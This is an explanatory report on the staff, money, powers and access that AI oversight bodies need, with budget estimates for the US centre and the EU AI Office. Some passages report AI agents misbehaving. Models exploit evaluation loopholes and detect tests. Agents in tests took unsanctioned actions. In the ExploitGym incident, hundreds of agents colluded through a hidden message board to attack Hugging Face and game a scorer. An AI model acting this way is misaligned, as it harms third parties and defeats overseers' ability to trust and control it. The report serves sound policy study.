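# Institutional capacity for AI safety: the organisations, staff and money that oversight needs

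## What oversight requires, and what capacity means

Oversight of advanced AI means that people outside the team that built a model find out what the developer and its models do, judge the risk, and get changes made. Institutional capacity is the staff, skills, money, equipment and procedures an organisation uses to do that work. It is related to AI law but distinct from it, because a statute can require an agency to assess AI models even if the agency employs nobody who has ever tested one.

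Governments began founding specialised bodies in 2023, and three have drawn most of the attention. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes itself as a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025.

The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Since 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

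The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which set it up by a decision of 24 January 2024 (OECD, *EU AI Office*, 2026). *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes the Office as the sole enforcer of the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models.

### What outsiders can see of a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use "general-purpose" for AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, so the same model may draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Which models belong to the frontier changes with every major release, so lawmakers have looked for a measurable criterion. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, as Schwab, Naidoo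 and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. This threshold is convenient but may become outdated. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model's performance by using more computation while it answers, which a training threshold does not include.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers typically write a set of tasks, give the model the tools it needs, run each task several times and score the results. Someone also has to read at least a sample of the transcripts, which are the full records of the model's outputs and actions in each run. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that a tool broke or that the model refused. A high score can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that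 models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations and can increasingly tell a test apart from real use.

Outsiders depend on the developer for nearly everything else. Before release, nobody outside the company can query the model unless the company gives them access. After release anyone can, but only through the public product, whose guardrails hide the upper limit of what the model can do and whose usage caps may keep a tester from collecting enough runs for a statistically sound result. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) make both points in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, and add that outside evaluators often cannot verify the technical information they receive. The training data, internal test results and safeguard designs stay private until the company shares them or a law forces it to.

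### The four functions

Oversight can be split into four functions: gathering information, testing, judging risk, and getting changes made. They need different people and take different amounts of time.

Gathering information covers whatever an oversight body learns without running the model itself, from sources such as safety plans, internal test results, incident reports and conversations with company staff. It needs little equipment beyond a secure way to receive and store confidential files. It does need people who know what those files should contain, because a company asked for "all relevant results" will send whatever it considers relevant. It also needs lawyers to frame the requests. Both are needed all year round, because incidents can happen at any time, not only around a model's release. Many governments have barely arranged for this function. In a survey of twenty jurisdictions,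 which did not include the United States or China, Schwab and colleagues recorded 127 prohibitions that bear on general-purpose AI, and 56 per cent of these assign no one to detect breaches. Of the rest, more than half rely on the regulated party to monitor itself.

Testing requires the most infrastructure. It needs software engineers to build test environments, and subject specialists, such as virologists or professional hackers, to write realistic tasks and recognise good answers. It also needs computing power and testing software. UK AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and it publishes some of its testing software for others to use. Tests must also be isolated from real systems and people. Schwab and colleagues report that AI agents took unsanctioned action against both nineteen times in ten evaluation runs, during capability tests that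 UK AISI described in July 2026.

Time is the scarcest input. Charnock and colleagues surveyed published evaluation reports and found that outside evaluators sometimes got no time before a release, sometimes less than a week, and at best more than twenty working days. UK AISI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, testers can design tests for the particular model, find the faults in those tests, and run them again. The developer's employees have to supervise the access, so longer access also takes more of their time.

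Judging risk from a test score means estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be, then comparing that with a standard of what is acceptable. This takes few machines and not many people, but the people are hard to find because they have to understand the test, the attackers who might misuse the model and the defences those attackers would meet. Some of that knowledge is secret. Josh Gottheimer, a US congressman, argued in November 2026 that private testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He was promoting his own bill, but the point about clearances holds regardless of the bill's merits. A standard of acceptable risk is often missing too. None of the 127 prohibitions in the survey by Schwab and colleagues defines a level of capability at which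 it takes effect, so an official who applies one has to choose the threshold.

An oversight body can sometimes secure a change by phoning a company and persuading it to tighten a filter, which uses up trust and senior staff time. At other times it may have to order the company to withdraw a product, which requires lawyers and evidence that will hold up in court, and often takes months. In either case, the body needs its testers again to check whether the fix works.

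### Capacity, legal power, access and independence

"Institutional capacity" is more helpful as a narrow term, because an agency can lack one of the things that make it effective and still have the rest. Writers on regulation often use it more broadly, to cover all of those things.

Capacity in the narrow sense belongs to the organisation itself and grows through hiring, buying and practice. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, list the practical requirements: staff who can test a system before use and monitor it afterwards, suitable infrastructure, and funding that continues after the government has announced its strategy. Continuity matters because much of the skill comes from experience. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that the expertise must be in place before the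 deployment it is meant to govern, and finds no jurisdiction that has done this.

Legal power is what the law lets a body compel others to do, such as hand over documents, open a model to testing or withdraw it from sale. The governance index in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sensibly has separate entries for a regulator with statutory powers and a national AI safety institute, since a country can have either without the other.

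Access is what a body can see and use. Charnock and colleagues divide it into contact with the model, information about the model, and time. With "black-box" contact, a tester sends questions and reads answers; "grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings; "white-box" access opens all of them and lets the tester train the model further. Access can be secured by law or by goodwill, and UK AISI relies on goodwill. If a company declines to show the institute a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). New York State's new testing programme has far more capacity than access. It has more than 80 scientists and the use of a large public-private computing facility, but it can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI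 models*.

Independence means being free to reach and report findings without interference from anyone with a stake in the result. The interested party may be a company or the body's own government. For example, two former US officials said in November 2026 that the US centre's leadership had recently been under instruction to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

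The four affect one another. A body that companies can refuse will see fewer models, so its staff will learn more slowly. But a shortage of each calls for a different remedy, as two invented bodies illustrate.

### A regulator without testers, a laboratory without powers

A regulator might have the power to fine an AI developer a share of its turnover, yet employ forty lawyers and nobody who has run an evaluation. A developer might then report that its model stayed below the company's danger threshold when tested for help with biological weapons. An experienced reader would ask whether the testers had switched off the safeguards, how many attempts they made at each task, and whether the model had the tools a real attacker would give it. The lawyers would see a complete report that arrived on time, and close the case. They could punish a late filing or a missing chapter, but not a misleading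 test, because they would not recognise one.

Such a regulator could hire outside help, as the EU AI Office does. Schwab and colleagues note that METR, a non-profit evaluator, has a contract to support the Office's methods for assessing loss-of-control risk, one of five lots in a larger purchase of technical assistance. This is a reasonable way to begin, but a regulator still needs some in-house expertise to specify the work and judge the quality of the reports.

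Suppose a laboratory has sixty excellent researchers but can only give advice. They test the same model with its safeguards off and find that it can guide a novice past a difficult step in making a pathogen. They inform the developer, which disputes their estimate of the risk and releases the model on schedule. The researchers can brief ministers, who may also have no power to intervene. They can publish, but that would alert people who could misuse the finding, and the researchers might not be invited to test the next model. Doubling the laboratory's budget would improve its evidence, but the developer could still ignore its advice.

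Advice can work, and it works best when the developer has little to lose by taking it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) credits UK AISI with more access to unreleased models than any other independent body, and the institute says that working closely with companies lets it support their safety decisions. The same analysis warns, however, that safety institutes cannot compel access or action in the most serious cases, and that closeness to the companies can weaken the willingness to enforce rules.

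The laboratory is the more common of the two invented bodies in real life, at least outside the United States and China. Almost all the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped lack the power to act on their findings, and no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU legally requires model developers to carry out evaluations. Their working paper draws on official texts, so it cannot show how much informal influence these bodies have.

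### One release, followed through

Suppose that a developer tells an oversight body it will release a new model in thirty days, and offers to cooperate.

The oversight body spends the first week gathering information. It asks for the company's own test results, a description of the safeguards and a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests. If nobody on its staff knows that developers can supply such a version, the body won't ask for it, and all its later tests will measure how often the model refuses instead of what it can do.

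Testing takes the next ten days. Suppose the model can break into a simulated company network in one attempt out of twenty. If the attempts are independent, a team with computing time for only ten has a 60 per cent chance of seeing no success (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times). With sixty attempts, the chance of missing the ability falls below 5 per cent. A shortage of computing time is hard to spot afterwards, because the team will truthfully report that it found no dangerous ability, just as it would for a harmless model.

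This team is well equipped and sees three successes in sixty attempts. Somebody now has to decide whether that is alarming. The answer depends on how the simulated network compares with real ones, what attackers can already do with other tools, and whether the safeguards will stop them from asking the model for help. The person who knows most about the attackers works for an intelligence agency. If nobody at the oversight body has the clearance to speak to that person, the body cannot draw a conclusion from the result, even though the count is correct.

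A week before the planned release, the body concludes that the developer should strengthen its filters and delay the release by two weeks. It can only ask for this unless it has the legal power to order it and lawyers who can write an order that will stand up in court. If its testers are busy with another company's model when the repaired version arrives, it has to rely on the developer's word that the repair worked.

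Under the US bill that Gottheimer introduced with Mike Lawler on 10 November 2026, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release. The agency would have thirty days for its review, with a possible thirty-day extension. MeriTalk reports that the developer may go ahead if the government fails to finish in time. An agency with too few testers could therefore lose its say over a dangerous model because it missed the deadline.

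## The organisations that share the work

Several organisations may examine the same model, so an agency that is short of testers can sometimes rely on another organisation's tests. Six kinds of organisation do this work, and each can do something that the others cannot.

A state testing institute, such as UK AISI or the US centre, employs scientists who test models for a government. Its staff can hold security clearances, so they can base tests on what intelligence agencies know about real attackers and report the full results to ministers.

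A regulator with enforcement powers, such as the EU AI Office, can make a company answer questions and punish it for refusing.

An independent evaluator is a non-governmental organisation that tests models it did not build. It can choose its own questions and work with several companies and governments at once. It can publish without a minister's approval, although the companies that give it access may attach conditions.

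An auditor is an outside organisation that checks whether a company meets a stated standard or its own commitments. An auditor can read minutes and interview staff to find out, for instance, whether the executive in charge of safety has the authority to stop a release, which a test of a model cannot show. The auditor then signs an opinion for others to rely on.

A company's safety team sees the model during training and can get it changed the same day, while outsiders usually see a nearly finished version. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of the final version could not have caught recent failures that arose much earlier in development. It concluded that outsiders need embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with an employee's access.

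Governments use the international network of institutes, which has no laboratory of its own, to agree on how to run tests, so that officials in one country can interpret results from another.

| Organisation | Gathering information | Testing | Judging risk | Getting changes made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State testing institute | Asks companies, usually without power to insist; can receive secret intelligence | Main task | Strong where the evidence is secret | Advises companies and ministers |
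| Regulator | Can demand documents | Often buys it in | Decides whether a company has met its legal duties | Orders and fines |
| Independent evaluator | Sees what the company agrees to show | Main task, often on one type of risk | Forms and publishes its own view | Persuasion and publicity |
| Auditor | Reads company records, by contract or by law | Mostly reviews tests that others ran | Judges compliance more than danger | Recommendations, or an unfavourable report |
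| Company safety team | Has the fullest access | From training onwards | Makes the first judgement, under commercial pressure | Can change the model directly |
| International network | Members share methods and findings | Joint exercises | Leaves it to members | No authority |

Only regulators and companies can make changes directly, and everyone else has to persuade one of them. A company's safety team has the most information and can get problems fixed fastest, but its managers also want to release the model, so its judgement needs an outside check.

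### METR and Apollo Research

METR and Apollo Research are two of the best-known independent evaluators, and they have taken different legal forms. METR is a non-profit that studies AI agents, which are models that take actions on a computer as well as writing text. It studies what agents can do without human help and whether they might escape their developers' control. Its policy is not to accept payment from companies for assessing them, though it does accept free use of their models.

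Apollo specialises in scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. It began in 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that handles money and legal duties for a project. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a company that can take investment and make a profit but also has a stated social purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its work was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a non-profit. The investment firm 50Y led its first funding round. To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo was the first to hold that seat.

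In 2026 Apollo Research named 36 staff on its website, 27 of them in technical posts. Many of these people do work other than testing models for outsiders. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), evaluations had become its "second priority", behind research into whether and how future models will scheme. Another team builds Watcher, a commercial product that lets companies monitor coding agents and block their actions. Apollo was also hiring for its three-person San Francisco office and preparing to open one in Washington. A government that plans to rely on Apollo for testing will compete with Apollo's own research and customers for the same few dozen people.

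### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was running on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outside researchers in to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the findings and the terms of the visit in unusual detail.

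Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. When they pointed out that this material was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided a broader set of 1,196. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in all and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not read that much text in the time, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, whose errors they could only partly check.

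They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had been using an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received exercises that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer.

The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to steal the solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked. This matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the solutions more carefully would not remove that reason for breaking in.

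METR published its report on 26 August, four weeks after the first visit. It could work this quickly because OpenAI cooperated, but OpenAI also set the limits. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs or the agents' later intrusion into its infrastructure. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the engagement, and allowed no more than thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. OpenAI published its own account on the same day as METR's report, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand.

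METR's staff knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledged that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

One reader, commenting on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted to the forum LessWrong, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted "NTSB-level access", referring to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the US. If companies refused, the reader argued, lawmakers should consider forcing them to submit to investigation after sufficiently severe incidents. METR itself made a milder request soon after the break-in became public. According to The Decoder, it urged companies to log such incidents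 systematically and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

### Laws that create a market for auditors

Illinois is the first US state to make large AI developers hire an outside auditor (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million whose models exceed the training threshold in California's Senate Bill 53. It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, and the company must commission a new audit every year.

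Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the audit's result. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which chiefly requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer writes this framework itself, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. The law gives the auditor no independent measure of how strict those thresholds should be, so a company with lax thresholds could earn a clean report by keeping to them.

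The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls, describe any material departures from the rules, and name the people who did the work. The developer then has thirty days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

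State officials also receive the redacted copy, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. This is a serious weakness because the passages most likely to be redacted, on security and dangerous capabilities, are the ones a state expert would most want to read.

If a developer skips the audit, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the first penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue. These penalties apply to developers, and the law creates no register or licence for auditors, so a careless auditor mainly risks its reputation.

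California has begun to fill that gap with two laws that its governor signed in September 2026. The first, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public register of auditors. The state's Government Operations Agency must open the register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct audits covered by the law without registering. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it, or accept an audit if a financial or personal tie would impair their independence. Members of the public can report misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these rules, and their licensing board investigates complaints about them.

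The second law is more ambitious about expertise but entirely voluntary. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) creates a status called "independent verification organization" for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risk. The agency must write the criteria by 1 January 2028. Applicants must show their qualifications and propose benchmarks and methods. The agency must also establish procedures for suspending or removing an organisation that take account of conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Each organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

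Developers do not have to hire any of these organisations, but the law gives them a modest incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier version of the law that included a state commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for auditors to apply. The final law has no such commission, so the agency must build on existing standards and on advice from working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies.

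Checking auditors also takes capacity. In 2025 the Government Operations Agency expected an earlier version of California's register to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The timing is also awkward because the Illinois audits start in 2028, a year before California has to open its register.

At the federal level, audits remain voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Breaking the accord carries no legal penalty, but a company that takes it seriously may hire an auditor well before Illinois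 requires one.

The federal government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. The framework was still confidential on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. This secrecy means an auditor cannot tell what federal reviewers have already checked, which makes it harder to divide the work sensibly.

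Congress may eventually require audits as well. According to DLA Piper, they are under consideration in a bipartisan discussion draft called the "Great American AI Act". Illinois can let developers follow federal rules instead of its own if those rules include audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

### How much to leave to private bodies

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a general case for private verification in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, governments would set the outcomes they want, license private regulators, and require AI companies to hire one. These regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and could draw on investment and technical talent that a government department would struggle to attract.

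Events in 2026 give this argument some support. METR's team was inside OpenAI sixteen days after the end of the period it examined. Apollo could raise money from investors to expand, whereas a public institute would have to wait for a budget. Private employers can also set salaries outside a civil service pay scale. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, made a political argument as well, saying that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks, according to his office.

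Competition is the weakest part of the case for private regulators. They will compete on rigour only if someone rewards it, and a developer that selects and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark rely on government licensing to prevent this, but a licensing authority would need its own specialists to recognise a poor audit.

Congressman Josh Gottheimer has objected that private testers lack security clearances. His objection holds when a judgement depends on classified information about attackers. A government could give some private staff clearances, but it would then control who may work as an evaluator.

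Competent auditors are also scarce. Citizen Portal reports that at a hearing on a draft of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors. The Chamber warned that a register without such standards would "breed distrust". The Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for the bill, compared AI audits with the audited financial statements that businesses depend on. That comparison also supports the Chamber's argument, because financial auditors work to detailed accounting rules that took decades to develop. AI auditors have no comparable rules, and the people who could write them are often the people evaluators, institutes and AI companies are trying to hire.

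Private organisations' lack of power to compel companies is harder to fix by hiring. METR saw more transcripts because OpenAI agreed to provide them, and it would have had no remedy if OpenAI had refused. A law can give a private body some of the state's authority, as in Illinois, where a developer will have to open its records to the auditor. That arrangement suits routine compliance checks, but a government still needs its own testers for secret threats and a regulator for companies that resist.

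### The international network and smaller countries

Most governments cannot afford to do all this alone. Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members mostly compare and improve testing methods, and the network cannot give orders to companies.

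Several members built their national institutes on organisations that already existed. Singapore placed its institute in a university research centre, and Japan put its own in a public agency for information technology. France linked four public bodies without creating a new legal entity. Using existing organisations saves time and money, though the staff may have other duties to the host organisation.

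In a joint test, several institutes run the same exercise on the same model and compare their results. American, British and Singaporean testers tried this in 2024 with an open model from Meta, and found that small differences in method could change the scores. A later exercise in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, showed that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. In 2025 members moved on to testing AI agents, covering fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

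A small country gains most from sharing the work when a test is expensive and the result is the same everywhere. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen does not depend on where they live, so there is little point in every government hiring virologists to find out. By taking part, a small country can also have the tests cover its own language, which a large foreign institute might otherwise neglect.

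Relying on others has limits. If a company shows its model to one institute on confidential terms, partner governments might receive the conclusion without the transcripts behind it. The test may also miss local conditions. If British testers found that a model refuses to help with fraud in English, Kenyan officials would still need to know whether it refuses in Kiswahili and whether it recognises a scam built around mobile payments. They could reuse the British software and method, but they would need a few people of their own to adapt the test, run it and notice when a result looks wrong.

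## Estimating the staff and budget that the tasks require

A government that decides to employ its own testers has to work out how many it needs. Officials usually start from the document that assigns the duties. They break each duty into tasks, estimate how many people each task needs, multiply by the yearly cost of a post, and add shared expenses such as computing power. The number of people per task is the hard part to estimate, because few organisations have tested frontier models for long enough to know how much labour it takes.

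In 2026, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated the staff and budget that the US centre, then called CAISI, needed for its tasks. It published its main assumptions, so anyone can redo the calculation and see which ones matter.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute took its list of the centre's duties from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement of the centre's new mandate a month earlier. The plan recommends actions to agencies but does not bind them. Because the cost depends on how much of the plan the centre takes on, the Institute priced two versions.

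A "limited" centre would cost $26 million a year, close to the $27 million the administration requested for fiscal 2027. It would test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would also write baseline standards and send a small team to international standards bodies. It could not run hackathons or do joint research with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

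An "equipped" centre would cost $84 million a year and could do everything on the list. It would run more tests, more often, and help intelligence agencies decide what to collect about foreign AI projects. It would also help set up a network for banks, utilities and others to report AI-enabled attacks. The Institute divided the equipped centre's duties into four workstreams.

| Workstream | Yearly cost | Implied posts | Main work |
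|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 | Hiring leading researchers, joint research, hackathons |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 | Building tests for national security risks, writing shared standards |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 | Testing new models, studying the results, tracking foreign competitors |
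| Sharing findings and working with industry | $10.2 million | 29 | International standards, exchanges with companies and agencies |

The Institute published the costs. Each number of posts is the cost divided by $350,000, the Institute's all-in cost per post.

The Institute estimated how many people each workstream needed by speaking to members of leading evaluation organisations and comparing its figures with staffing at similar bodies, such as UK AISI. This is a reasonable way to start, and perhaps the only one available. But staffing at those bodies reflects what other governments have chosen to pay for, and it may be too small for the work.

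The Institute estimated that a post costs about $350,000 a year. It started with $195,200, the 2025 salary in Washington for the top step of GS-15, the highest grade on the ordinary federal pay scale. It then multiplied this by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone.

The centre would also need managers, administrators and people to prepare briefings. The Institute allowed one of these support posts for every six to ten technical posts, in line with UK AISI and METR. It added 10 per cent to the total staff cost for other overheads. It then added 10 per cent of the resulting sum for contracts and grants to outside experts, and 8 per cent of the same sum for computing.

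### Working the sum backwards

The Institute's text gives no total headcount for either version, but the percentages imply one. The total budget is 1.298 times the cost of staff (1.10 × 1.18). Dividing $84 million by 1.298 leaves $64.7 million for staff, enough for about 185 posts at $350,000 each. The remaining $19.3 million covers about $6.5 million for overheads, $7.1 million for contracts and grants, and $5.7 million for computing. The same calculation gives about 57 posts for the limited centre.

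The budget does not match the Institute's stated range of six to ten technical posts for each support post. The four workstreams add up to $52.0 million, which pays for about 149 technical staff. That leaves $12.7 million of the staff budget for managers and support, which pays for about 36 posts, or one for about every four technical posts. Keeping to the Institute's range would require only 15 to 25 support posts and would reduce the total to between $74 million and $79 million.

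Some of the gap may come from how the Institute classified staff; for example, it may have counted senior managers separately from the support posts in its ratio. It also gave the total as "at least $84 million" in its summary but "up to $84M" in its appendix. The Institute's public spreadsheet itemises the costs, and counting the support posts there should show where the extra $5 million to $10 million comes from. The discrepancy is at most 12 per cent of the total, so it does not change the scale of what the centre would need.

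### Which assumptions matter

The Institute may have counted some overhead twice. It based the multiplier of 1.8 on NIST's accounts for fiscal 2025, in which spending on internal operations came to 1.78 times salaries. That ratio leaves out outside contracts and grants, but spending on internal operations would normally include benefits, buildings, equipment and administration, so it is unclear what the additional 10 per cent covers. Without it, the equipped centre would cost about $76 million. NIST also runs physical laboratories with expensive instruments, so its average may be too high for a team that works mainly on computers. But an AI testing centre may need secure rooms and networks for classified work, which cost more than ordinary offices.

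The estimate uses one salary for every post, which the Institute acknowledges overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. These errors partly cancel out. If each of the 36 support posts cost $100,000 less than estimated, the $3.6 million saved would be enough to pay thirty senior researchers an extra $120,000 each. The total could therefore be about right even if the centre could hire no senior researchers at the assumed salary.

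The computing allowance deserves the most suspicion, because the Institute calculated it as a percentage of staff and overhead costs. The cost of running tests depends mainly on the number of models, tasks and attempts, and on how long each attempt takes, rather than on how many people the centre employs.

Suppose the centre tests twenty models a year on 500 tasks each, and makes ten attempts at each task. That comes to 100,000 runs, so $5.7 million allows $57 for each run. If it makes sixty attempts at each task to catch abilities that appear only occasionally, the allowance drops to $9.50. That is plenty for a short answer, but it may not cover an AI agent that works on a computer for many hours.

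The number of attempts is also likely to grow because, according to the Institute, a model's performance increasingly depends on its scaffolding, the software and tools that testers put around it. To find out the most a model can do, testers have to try several versions of the scaffolding, and each version adds another set of runs. A team that tries five versions on every task could need five times the computing power, but no more staff.

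A centre can keep the cost of computing off its own budget, as UK AISI does by using public computing facilities and METR does by accepting free use of companies' models. If the US centre had similar help, 8 per cent might be enough. Somebody would still have to pay for the computing, however, and a centre that relies on free access to developers' models might have to cut a test short if a developer limited that access.

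The Institute also assumed that many tests could run for years without major updates. It expected the centre to hire engineers early to build the tests and later move them to other work, such as running evaluations. This plan looks optimistic, because a test stops being informative once every new model passes it, and testers also have to close the loopholes that models find. The 70 people who build evaluations and standards may therefore have to keep rebuilding them, with little time left for other work.

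The table shows how the total for the equipped centre changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Yearly total |
|---|---|
| As published | $84 million |
| One support post for every six technical posts | $79 million |
| One support post for every ten technical posts | $74 million |
| No separate 10 per cent for overheads | $76 million |
| Computing at 16 per cent instead of 8 | $90 million |
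| Computing at 30 per cent | $100 million |

None of these changes brings the cost near that of the limited centre. The full list of duties costs more than three times as much as the short one, so the choice of duties affects the cost much more than the details of the costing do.

### The proposal for $100 million

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, reached a similar figure without publishing a calculation. He sponsored the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give the US centre a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. An authorisation permits spending but does not provide the money. Obernolte's one-line *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) would have changed the $20 million to $100 million.

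Obernolte withdrew it when the House Science Committee considered the bill in June 2026. He called $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but acknowledged that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. He expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for a full House vote. At a hearing the following month, when the bill still provided $20 million, he said that the sum would be "closer to $100 million a year", FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported.

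By the Institute's formula, $20 million would pay for about 44 posts, fewer than in the limited centre, and $100 million would pay for about 220. Obernolte's figure is close to the Institute's $84 million, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because he gave no breakdown and may have rounded up an estimate he had seen rather than reaching his figure independently.

The House Science Committee passed amendments that added to the centre's duties, but none that raised its budget. According to the committee, the amendments called for standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and assessments of trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to replace a fixed cap on the centre's technical experts with permission to hire as many as its work required. He said the right number was not yet clear, Roll Call reported.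 If a legislature adds tasks while it waits for a reliable estimate of their cost, the centre's managers have to decide which tasks to neglect.

### European estimates

The European Commission had to estimate the cost of extra duties when it proposed changes to the EU AI Act in November 2025. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would have the EU AI Office supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company makes both the system and the model. The Office would also supervise AI in very large online platforms and search engines, and run a "sandbox" in which companies can try out systems under its guidance before selling them.

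The Commission estimated that this work would need 53 full-time posts. The tasks ranged from examining datasets and source code to handling complaints and imposing penalties. The AI Office could fill 15 of the posts by moving existing staff: five contract staff with legal and procedural expertise, five permanent officials, three people for the sandbox and two to manage IT tools. The other 38 posts would be new.

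The proposal explains in some detail where the 15 people would come from, but the workload is less certain. The Commission listed the number of AI systems under the Office's supervision as something to track once work began, although it is hard to know whether 53 people are enough without a rough idea of that number.

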